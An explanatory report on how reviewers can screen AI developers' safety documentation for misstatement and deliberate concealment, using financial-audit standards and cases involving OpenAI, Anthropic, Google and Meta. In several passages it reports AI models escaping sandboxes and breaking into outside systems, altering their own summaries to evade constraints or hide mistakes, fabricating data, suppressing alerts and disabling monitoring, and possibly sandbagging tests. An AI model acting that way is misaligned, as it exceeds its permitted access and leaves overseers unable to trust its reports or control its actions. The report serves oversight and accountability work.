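# Screening AI developers' safety documentation for misstatement and intentional concealment

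## Safety documentation and who reviews it

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety documentation describing how dangerous those models could be and how the companies limit the danger. A developer tests a new model for abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon, compares the results with limits it has set for itself, and reports the outcome. Governments, business customers and investors act on these reports, but few of them could repeat the tests, and most of the evidence stays inside the company. Unless somebody checks the documentation, they have to trust the developer.

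Reviewers screen the documents for misstatement, meaning any statement or omission that leaves a reader with a false belief, whatever its cause. The worst cases involve intentional concealment, where someone knowingly withholds a fact that the reviewer would need. Much of the screening method comes from financial auditors, drug regulators and research-integrity investigators, who have long experience with both.

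### The documents

A developer's safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities will trigger which safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, introduced the concept in 2023, and sixteen companies committed to publishing a framework around the time of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025. Nine of them contain capability thresholds, the points at which an ability becomes dangerous enough to require new safeguards. For example, in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. It can break or rewrite that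 promise, but it makes a factual claim only when it says it has kept the promise for a particular model.

Developers usually make claims about filtering training data in a system card, the report they publish with a model to describe its test results and safeguards. In the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which has since been superseded, OpenAI says it filters training data to reduce personal information and uses classifiers (programs that sort content by type) to "help prevent or reduce" the use of harmful material. Outsiders cannot see the data, and OpenAI doesn't say how much harmful material the classifiers catch, so the statement would be true even if they caught only one harmful document in a thousand.

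In a risk report, the developer weighs test scores and safeguards together and judges how much danger remains. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issues such reports, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions several METR reviews of them over the past year. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by a model, among the first audits at the lowest of their four proposed assurance levels. A judgement about remaining danger is harder to call false than a test score, since omissions can make it lopsided even when every fact in the report is right. Anthropic says openly that it has to leave things out, because some details would help attackers and others are commercially sensitive.

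The safety case comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use. In the paper's illustrative sketch, the objective is to keep the yearly chance that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million. The sketch then argues that the model lacks the abilities to cause such an event. It allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and tooling and for some further training. Once the model has used up that allowance, the developer must write a new case. A safety case can fail even when all its evidence is sound, because the inference drawn from that evidence may be wrong.

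*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but dropped much of the practice behind it. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, whereas AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. The risk is "paper safety", safety engineers' term for a document that approves a conclusion without scrutinizing it. The paper's evidence comes from the research literature, not from any company's own safety case, so its criticism is more a warning about AI safety cases in general than a finding against a developer.

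An incident report is a developer's account of something that went wrong. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sandbox, a closed-off environment for testing, and broken into at least one other company's systems. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, traces the problem to two months earlier, when models in training found a way onto the internet. Incident reports make claims about the order and extent of events, and when staff first noticed something can matter as much as the damage.

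### The claims inside one sentence

If a system card states that "the model did not reach our threshold for biological risk", that one sentence contains at least five factual claims, any of which can be false while the others are true.

- The developer ran the test. Most thresholds describe an ability in words and set no pass mark, so the sentence could rest on a trial with novices, a set of exam questions or an expert's opinion. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic used novice trials, tasks in obtaining pathogens and a public set of biology questions. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often omit the method and sometimes the names of outside evaluators, which leaves a reader guessing what "the test" was.
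- The developer ran it on this model. Companies keep many checkpoints, which are saved copies from different stages of training. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a watchdog group, OpenAI answered that outside testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. A score from an early checkpoint may be perfectly honest and still describe a model that nobody can use. Even with the same checkpoint, a new tool or a looser filter can change what the product does.
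- The testers tried hard enough. The term for this is elicitation, the effort to bring out the best performance a model is capable of. A model may score low because it refused the questions or because testers gave it no tools, and neither shows what a determined misuser could get from it. Only seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared include a commitment on this point.
- The developer reported all the results. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", and OpenAI decides what is relevant. A single number can also hide a choice about which runs to count. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the measurement depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating by the model. METR said so. A reader who sees only a headline figure has no way of knowing that there was a choice.
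- The developer fixed the threshold before it saw the results. All twelve frameworks provide for updates, which is sensible in a young field, but it means that a reviewer needs the version in force when testing began. The change need not look like a change. If OpenAI measured "meaningful help" against today's tools instead of those of 2021, a model would add less to what novices already have, and it could drop below the line with every test score the same.

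OpenAI recently split up one of its own claims in a similar way. In November 2026 it engaged Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, to assess whether its models could covertly work against their developers. Zvi's commentary on the programme, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will examine: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The split is useful because it shows that the third claim depends on the fourth. If the monitors cannot detect such reasoning, a clean record from internal use may only mean that nobody saw the attempts.

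None of the five component claims addresses whether a model below the threshold is safe. Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must justify the thresholds themselves, and that showing compliance with a framework is not enough. Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, sees a more modest role for the published documents, which do not verify safety but let outsiders inspect particular claims one at a time.

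### Who reads the documents and who checks them

Regulators are a growing part of the readership. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. New York and Illinois have followed with similar requirements. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a bargain in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies gain the power to verify it. Business customers and public agencies use the documents to decide what to buy, often without AI specialists of their own. Investors and insurers want to know their exposure, and some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether.

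These readers mostly see what the public sees. Brundage and colleagues point out that published information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether a company softened or withheld bad findings.

Internal auditors and safety staff have the most access, since they can in principle open any record. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models (accounts of how harm could occur) behind the thresholds. But these reviewers work for the company whose claims they check, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow a review or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule.

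Contracted evaluators see only what their contracts allow. As of December 2025, most could only send the model questions and read its answers, as an ordinary user can. METR had much more access for GPT-5.6 Sol. It had the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual guardrails), the raw chain of thought (the text a model writes while working out an answer), and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about its key claims. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

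Since October 2026 some evaluators have worked inside the companies. According to Anthropic, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data and some details of model design.

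OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November, names four assessors, each with its own subject and terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. METR will examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

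In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask for staff who are not on its pre-approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The rule most relevant to concealment is that Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

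Time also limits a review, because reviewers can be given more files than they have time to read. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated OpenAI after the July incident and had a total of six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their admission that the volume of material forced them to delegate heavily to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

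Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release. In a few cases, developers have shown government testers chains of thought and internal documents. The two institutes have also found safety problems that developers then fixed. However, companies take part voluntarily, and most governments struggle to recruit enough people with the necessary skills.

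Watchdog groups have the least information. The Future of Life Institute relied on OpenAI's survey answers, and Not For Private Gain worked from the company's public disclosure. Such groups can notice when two public statements contradict each other, but they cannot detect a test that the developer ran and never mentioned.

### The starting problem

In November 2025 OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* presented outside assessment as a way to "validate safety claims". Two months later Brundage and colleagues wrote that "no mechanism exists to confidently confirm" that such claims are accurate. In their view, people outside the companies must either take every developer at its word or rely on weak signals, such as reviews with very little access or how trustworthy the leadership seems. The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce,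 and all three organisations could gain work from the audits it recommends. But OpenAI also gave some support to the diagnosis in November 2026, when it said that there were currently no standards for embedded evaluations.

Besides the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, there is now some law on outside review. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* credits three US states with the groundwork for independent audits. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would place outside evaluators inside the leading companies. Brundage and colleagues had listed giving auditors the same access as a normal employee as one route towards the higher levels of assurance, at which a review could begin to address deliberate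 deception. METR's place at Anthropic is probably the closest anyone has come to trying this arrangement.

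## Honest error, misleading selection and intentional concealment

Financial auditors treat the falsity of a statement and the intent behind it as separate findings. Reviewers of safety documentation need to do the same, because it is often fairly easy to show that a system card was wrong and very hard to show that anyone meant it to be. The most useful definitions are in *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which covers fraud in financial audits and applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

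### The definitions

Under the standard, a misstatement comes from either fraud or error, depending on whether the underlying action was intentional. If an engineer deletes the runs in which a model did something dangerous, and a colleague unaware of this writes up the rest, the misstatement is intentional even though the colleague is honest, because the engineer intended the deletion that produced it. A reviewer who interviews only the person who wrote a system card may therefore miss an intentional misstatement.

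Auditors can usually work out what a correct account would have looked like because accounting rules define it. Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that in the United States an independent board writes those rules under a federal regulator, whereas AI developers write their own. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that made the allegation in the GPT-5.3-Codex case below. Without shared rules, a misstatement in safety documentation has to mean a statement or omission that leaves a reader with a false belief. This test is looser because two careful readers can interpret the same sentence differently, and the reviewer must decide which reading was reasonable before asking whether it was false.

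A misstatement is material if it could change a decision that a reasonable reader would base on the document. The IAASB considers who committed a fraud and why, as well as its size. Even a small fraud by a senior manager is ordinarily material, because it raises doubts about the person responsible for the company's controls. A small adjustment can also be material if managers made it to hit a target.

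Safety thresholds work much like earnings targets, in that a small error matters more when the result is close to the limit. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred deployment of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, xAI a week later released a model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit didn't apply to a coding model, and afterwards released another that scored 49%. Nothing suggests that the 49% is wrong, but if it were two points too low, that model would have been over the limit.

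Fraud is narrower than misstatement. The IAASB defines it as an intentional act by a manager, board member, employee or outsider that uses deception to gain "an unjust or illegal advantage". A deliberate falsehood is therefore fraud only if it is used to gain such an advantage, which for a developer might be launching earlier, winning a contract or avoiding an expensive safeguard. Because the definition concerns individuals, a company can publish a fraudulent test result that its chief executive sincerely believes.

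Somebody can intentionally conceal information without stating anything false, by knowingly withholding what the reviewer would need. The IAASB lists intentional omission alongside forgery as a way of producing fraudulent accounts, and it mentions obscuring a disclosure as well as leaving one out. A declared redaction, such as a passage the developer says it removed for security reasons, is different because the reviewer at least knows that something is missing and can ask for it.

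Even with this evidence, an auditor does not determine whether fraud has legally occurred. The standard instead uses the term "suspected fraud", which covers even an outsider's allegation of fraud once it reaches the auditor, who then has to look into it. A reviewer of AI safety documentation has good reason to show the same restraint. The reviewer can write that a statement was false, that a named team knew by a certain date and that the company left it uncorrected, but a court must decide whether that amounts to fraud.

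### Between error and fraud

ISA 240 classifies misstatements only as intentional or unintentional. Many disputes over safety documentation fall between a typing mistake and a plan to deceive, and the best way to classify them is by what the authors knew or believed when they published.

A negligent author believes the statement but has not taken reasonable care to check it. The newsletter Ninzaverse, a second-hand source, reports that OpenAI admitted breaking one of its own safety rules while training at least seven released GPT-5 models. This went on for months, and OpenAI noticed only after staff had built an automated detector. If the company had told readers during that time that it was keeping the rule, the statement would have been false but sincere. Before calling it negligent, a reviewer would want to know how hard the detector was to build and whether anyone had asked for one earlier.

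A reckless author sees a serious chance that a statement is false and publishes it anyway. English law treats this as fraud. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords held that a false statement is fraudulent if its maker did not care whether it was true, but not if the maker honestly believed it, even if that belief was careless.

In November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during experimental testing, yet "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. That phrase doesn't separate knowledge from honest error, because only someone who has seen a sign can ignore it. The complaint also alleges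 that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But a developer can know that a safeguard is weak without knowing that a published description of it is false, and the description is a lie only if the developer knows it is false.

No court has tested these claims. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has made an extensive and transparent effort to address it.

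Optimistic judgement is harder to catch, because the authors believe their conclusion and can defend it. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, on the "enormous amount of pressure" it created to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. He may well be right, but the pressure would still matter, because ten defensible calls that all favour launch can produce a one-sided report without anyone lying.

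The IAASB describes a similar drift in company accounts, where managers begin by adjusting a few assumptions and some, under pressure, go on to commit fraud. It acknowledges that auditors find it difficult to tell fraud from error in matters of judgement such as estimates. One of its remedies is to compare earlier estimates with actual outcomes. A reviewer could do the same with a developer's past statements about what its models could not do.

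An ambiguous statement is true on one reasonable reading and false on another. The authors may have missed the ambiguity, or they may have noticed it and left it in so they could choose the convenient reading later, and the text looks the same either way.

In selective reporting, each statement can be true while the choice of statements misleads. Google's statements about its updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini models, come close to this. In February 2026 the updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had run further evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe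 to launch. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, Google's first answer was false as well as selective, though the spokesperson may only have been repeating what a product team said. Google's deployment logs would show which model users had that week.

### When the model deceives its developer

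A falsehood in safety documentation can come from the model as well as from the people who write it or their colleagues. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists sandbagging among the abilities that OpenAI studies, and defines it as responding to a safety or capability test in a way that "significantly diverges from performance under real conditions". This definition covers behaviour, so applying it does not require a theory of what the model wants. If a model sandbagged and nobody noticed, OpenAI would publish a low score in good faith, and the system card would be false. Under ISA 240 this would be an error, because a model is not among the people whom the IAASB lists as capable of fraud.

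The incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 are smaller, but some would also have led an evaluator who read only the model's summaries or final answer to record something untrue. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes an unreleased model that altered the summaries it used to continue its work, to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of this. GPT-5.6 Sol altered summaries during training to cover up mistakes. Another model could not find the earnings figures that a user wanted, so it made some up and presented them as data from the requested source.

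Monitoring has the same weakness. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

A developer can claim honest error only until it learns what the model did. OpenAI published six incidents on 16 September 2026, but The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one of them to October 2025 and another to April 2026. OpenAI says it had no systematic approach and often waited until it could collect several cases into one report. That is plausible, and Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months late, so delay alone is a weak sign of intent. A reviewer would still want to compare the date staff understood each incident with the dates of all system cards released between then and disclosure.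 OpenAI's new disclosure framework could help, because any employee can now flag an incident for investigation, and those flags, if the company keeps them, give a date when somebody knew about it.

A developer can also avoid finding out whether its test results are wrong. The OpenAI framework proposes either a test method that overcomes sandbagging or a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. A developer that has reason to suspect sandbagging but reports the raw score without testing for underperformance has moved from honest error towards recklessness, even though the model did the deceiving.

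### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed clause

OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* with a new coding model on 5 February 2026. It was the first launch OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, which it did as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by leaving out misalignment safeguards, which are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or works against them.

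The argument is about a table in the framework. One column lists the safeguards that OpenAI requires at each level. For High cybersecurity, it includes misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. In the next column, which explains the risk, OpenAI describes danger "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction. OpenAI said in the system card that it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous. It explained that it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model has both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy.

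A separate table in the framework gives OpenAI some support. It lists possible responses to long-range autonomy, including a misalignment safeguards report for any model at the High level in any category. Because the row is about long-range autonomy, the requirement can reasonably be read as applying only to models that have it, although the sentence itself doesn't state that condition.

Outside readers mostly sided with the Midas Project. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, as saying that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, agreed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more useful evidence because it was written before the dispute. It lists misalignment safeguards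 among the requirements triggered by the High level, but adds "probably". That qualification seems about right, since the text favours the Midas Project's reading, but not so clearly that OpenAI's must be insincere.

OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with frontier safety laws, including California's SB 53, which forbids misleading statements about compliance. It said it had found no long-range autonomy in the model, based on substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. But OpenAI had conceded in the card that it lacked a robust test for this ability and had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

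OpenAI did not hide much. In the card, it admits the ambiguity, the missing test, and that its monitoring, which did not check activity in real time, would have been inadequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. A company trying to deceive its readers would be unlikely to publish that. But someone who stopped after the first page could have come away with a false belief, because OpenAI says in the introduction that it is "activating the associated safeguards", and Gallagher found the admission about the missing standard on page 29.

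On the public evidence, OpenAI's failure to settle this disputed reading before the launch is closer to negligence than to fraud. Internal records could strengthen or weaken OpenAI's case. Drafts of the framework from early 2025 would help OpenAI if they attached the autonomy condition to the safeguards and an editor later accidentally removed it. Minutes of the Safety Advisory Group would be stronger evidence, because if the group applied the two-part test when it reviewed the model, the reading was at least sincere.

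If staff had instead planned on the safeguards being required, found that they would not be ready, and only then noticed the ambiguity, the note in the card would be a cover story. The conduct would resemble what the IAASB calls intentional misapplication of a reporting framework, which is a form of fraud even when every figure is correct. OpenAI says it realised the problem "recently", so a reviewer can ask for the date and for the message in which somebody first raised it.

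The attack on Hugging Face reopened the dispute. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, had apparently operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that long-range autonomy was evident. The attack is weak evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model, but much better evidence about the later ones. OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 as High too, and by the company's own reading, the safeguards were required once a model had both High capability and long-range autonomy. It is still unclear when OpenAI first had evidence of that autonomy.

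The next level, Critical, requires previously unknown exploits "of all severity levels", a phrase Johnston himself found vague. He thought it unclear whether the exploits used against Hugging Face would qualify. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about this and promised a technical report instead.

An innocent ambiguity can become deliberate if a company fails to correct it, so OpenAI's later actions also matter. In the February card, it promised clearer wording in future versions. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that by August it was rewriting the whole framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that the company now monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. These changes reduce the risk of a repeat but provide little evidence of what anyone believed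 in February.

### Anthropic's tests with a live connection

At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had internet access but were told in the test instructions that they did not. Anadolu Agency reported that the breaches affected three organisations and that the misconfigured evaluations went back to April.

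The false statement here was in the instructions to a model, so it was not necessarily a misstatement to readers. Evaluators often give models fictional scenarios, which is legitimate as long as the published report explains them. But Anthropic's testers apparently believed this one, and any report that described the tests as isolated would have been false for the same reason. The results would also need rechecking, because a model with a live connection might have looked up an answer, and a model told to treat everything as an exercise shows little about how it behaves when it has reason to think the target is real.

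If Anthropic's account is right, the original mistake was an honest error, though possibly a negligent one, because testers can check whether a machine can reach the internet. Nobody had an obvious reason to expose real organisations on purpose, but the company did have an obvious reason to keep quiet afterwards, which was to avoid embarrassment and perhaps a delayed launch. A reviewer should therefore concentrate on the months between the first breach and the disclosure.

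Network logs would show when the models first reached outside systems, and internal tickets would show whether anyone read an alert. If nobody understood what had happened until July, the case remains one of honest error. If an engineer reported the connection in May and a colleague decided to leave it out of the next system card, that would be intentional concealment, even if the misconfiguration was an accident. Evidence that Anthropic warned the affected organisations as soon as it knew would count against concealment.

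Anthropic made the disclosure itself, which counts in its favour, but it counts for less because, according to The Free Press Journal, the announcement came after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. Anthropic may have searched its old records because of that news, or it may have already known and decided that staying silent had become riskier. Both explanations fit the public timeline, and only dated internal messages could show which is right.

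### Llama 4 on the LMArena leaderboard

Meta's case is a clear public example of selection, though it concerns a marketing claim rather than safety documentation. LMArena ranks models by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which they prefer. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417, which ranked second. The score came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and had not released. LMArena later ranked the downloadable version about 32nd.

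Meta had labelled the variant, so the claim was literally true, but a reader could easily conclude that the downloadable model was the second best in the world. LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy did not match what it expected, and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Meta replied that it experiments with all types of custom variants. Its head of generative AI denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions.

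*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) then reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena before the launch. LMArena disputed parts of the paper. The number of variants matters because scores are noisy. If a company tests 27 equally good variants and picks the one with the highest score, that score will on average exceed the true value by about two standard errors, assuming the errors are independent and normally distributed.

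Meta plainly chose the variant on purpose, but that does not mean it intended to deceive. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. His remark makes an innocent mix-up less likely, but he did not run the team, and the remark does not establish what the team expected readers to understand.

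Staff messages could show whether Meta meant to mislead readers. If the staff who wrote the announcement thought that "experimental chat version" was warning enough, they misjudged their readers. If somebody proposed the chat version because people would mistake its rank for that of the released model, Meta intended the false belief. An early draft with a plainer label would suggest intent, especially alongside a request to shorten it. So would any continued use of the 1417 figure after LMArena had complained. In a system card, a developer would instead have an incentive to report the variant with the lowest score for dangerous abilities. A reviewer could spot that selection only with a dated list of every variant the developer had tested.

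## Risk indicators: what to look for before testing any evidence

Reviewers start with the published document and some public knowledge of the company, and must decide from these which claims to check first. They don't yet have staff messages or a list of every variant the developer tested. Financial auditors start in much the same position and look for risk indicators, which are observable conditions that make a misstatement more likely. The IAASB says such conditions have often been present where frauds occurred, but they do not necessarily mean there is a fraud.

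### The fraud triangle

Auditors sort these conditions using the fraud triangle, a model that goes back to Donald Cressey's 1953 study of embezzlers. A person who commits fraud typically has a reason to do it (pressure), a chance to do it unnoticed (opportunity) and a way of justifying it to themselves (rationalisation). The strict version of the model requires all three at once, but the IAASB treats a condition as a fraud risk factor if it points to any one of them.

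Many of the examples in Appendix 1 of the IAASB's ISA 240 fit AI developers with little change. Its examples of pressure include the need for new financing to stay competitive, a pending share offering, and bonuses that depend on aggressive targets. Its examples of opportunity include a small group that dominates management, high turnover among senior managers and lawyers, and figures based on subjective judgements that are difficult to corroborate. Most conclusions in a risk report also rest on such judgements. An auditor may have no way to observe rationalisation, so the examples of it are indirect, such as managers who keep defending doubtful accounting as immaterial or who leave known weaknesses unrepaired.

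The pressure indicators are somewhat less useful in AI because nearly every leading developer is growing fast, competing hard and raising money. A reviewer therefore can't use these conditions to decide which company to suspect. Their timing is more useful, since a funding round that closes the week a model launches is relevant only to that model's system card.

ISA 240 also requires auditors to presume a risk of fraud in how a company records revenue, before they see any warning sign. The closest equivalent for a developer is probably a finding that a model falls just below a threshold. A reviewer could reasonably treat every such finding as high risk from the start.

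In Appendix 3 the IAASB lists signs that auditors find in the evidence itself, such as last-minute adjustments with a large effect on the results, missing documents, and vague or implausible answers. Elsewhere it mentions electronic files edited after they were supposedly final. These signs deserve more weight than the conditions in Appendix 1 because an unexplained late edit is an action somebody took, while a funding round shows only a possible motive.

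### Technical opacity as a fourth condition

*The AI-Fraud Diamond* (Zweers, Dey and Bhaumik, 2025) argues that the fraud triangle needs a fourth element for AI, technical opacity. Opportunity, in the paper's account, means weak oversight, which a company can fix with better controls. Opacity remains even under good controls, because nobody can fully see why the system behaves as it does. In the paper's example, a healthcare billing algorithm learns that more serious diagnoses bring faster approval and higher payments, and it begins to overbill without anyone having told it to.

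The example doesn't quite support the conclusion. Under ISA 240, the false bills, like a sandbagged test score, would be an error rather than fraud until somebody at the healthcare provider noticed the pattern and let it continue. Opacity makes it harder to find out whether anybody noticed.

The evidence for making opacity the fourth corner is thin. Zweers and colleagues interviewed four people with experience at two of the "Big Four" accounting firms. All four agreed that fraud is becoming harder to detect in complex systems, but two thought opacity still belonged under opportunity. One of the others was sympathetic but worried about overcomplicating the model. The researchers call the interviews exploratory and say that nobody has tried the diamond in a real audit. Four interviews can show that the idea makes sense to some practitioners, but not that opacity tends to accompany fraud.

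The paper's subject is also much wider than safety documentation. It covers poisoned training data, stolen models, discriminatory lending, deepfakes and phishing. Its closest topic to safety documentation is "ethics washing", in which a company makes superficial ethical commitments or overstates what its technology can do. The paper gives the example of Joonko, whose chief executive faced fraud charges for allegedly advertising AI functions and clients that the company did not have.

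One of the doubters, a senior director, had the most practical suggestion, to replace the abstract label with specific questions about who controls the model, whether its logic is documented, and whether anyone can verify the outcomes. A reviewer of safety documentation can ask these questions without deciding whether opacity is a separate condition, and it is simpler to keep them under opportunity.

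### When a missing detail counts

Every system card leaves something out, so a reviewer needs a baseline for deciding which omissions matter. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed one for dangerous capabilities in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that test a model's chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts, some from AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria in six groups.

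- **Threat relevance (3 criteria).** The developer explains which ability and which threat the test concerns, says what scores would rule the danger in or out, and gives a sample question with an answer.
- **Construction and grading (9).** The developer gives the number of questions, the answer format and scoring method, and the way experts wrote and checked the answer key. If people graded the answers, it says who they were, how they worked and how far they agreed. If a model did the grading, it names the model, describes the process and says whether anyone compared the grades with those of humans or another model.
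- **Elicitation (3).** The developer identifies the exact version tested, the safeguards active during the test, and the elicitation techniques that testers used.
- **Performance (3).** The developer reports representative scores, the uncertainty and number of runs, and any results under other test conditions.
- **Baselines (5).** If humans took the same test, the developer says who they were, how they scored, and how the organisers got them to do their best. If none did, it explains why and offers another comparison.
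- **Interpretation (5).** The developer connects its conclusion to the evidence and says what results would have overturned it. It also predicts near-term performance, states how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment, and describes any notable disagreements.

A developer earns full, half or no credit on each criterion, based only on information in the document itself. It can withhold sensitive details without losing credit if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government institute, that vouches for them in the report. A developer that cannot safely publish its prompts can usually still show them to such a party, so security alone doesn't usually justify a refusal to do so.

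STREAM measures how well a developer reports its tests, so a report on badly designed tests can earn full marks. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for organising published test results, includes a completeness check that can pass a field containing accurate information even when the most important part is missing. A careful developer could therefore pass the check on every field while intentionally concealing important information.

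McCaslin and colleagues wrote the first version for benchmarks alone, but they expect many of the criteria could carry over to areas such as cybersecurity. For red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, a reviewer can use the template in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). The template has fields for whether testing stopped at release, whether the testers were insiders or outside experts, how many took part and which methods they tried. METR's published list of risk-transparency questions can serve as a further baseline.

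Even some of the most detailed model reports leave out many of these details. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, chosen partly because they were among the most detailed available. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test of its o3 model and 8 of 22 for another. Google met no more than 5 of 19 for any test of Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all failed to meet the same seven criteria, which included providing a sample question, full elicitation details and a concrete statement of what would have overturned the conclusion.

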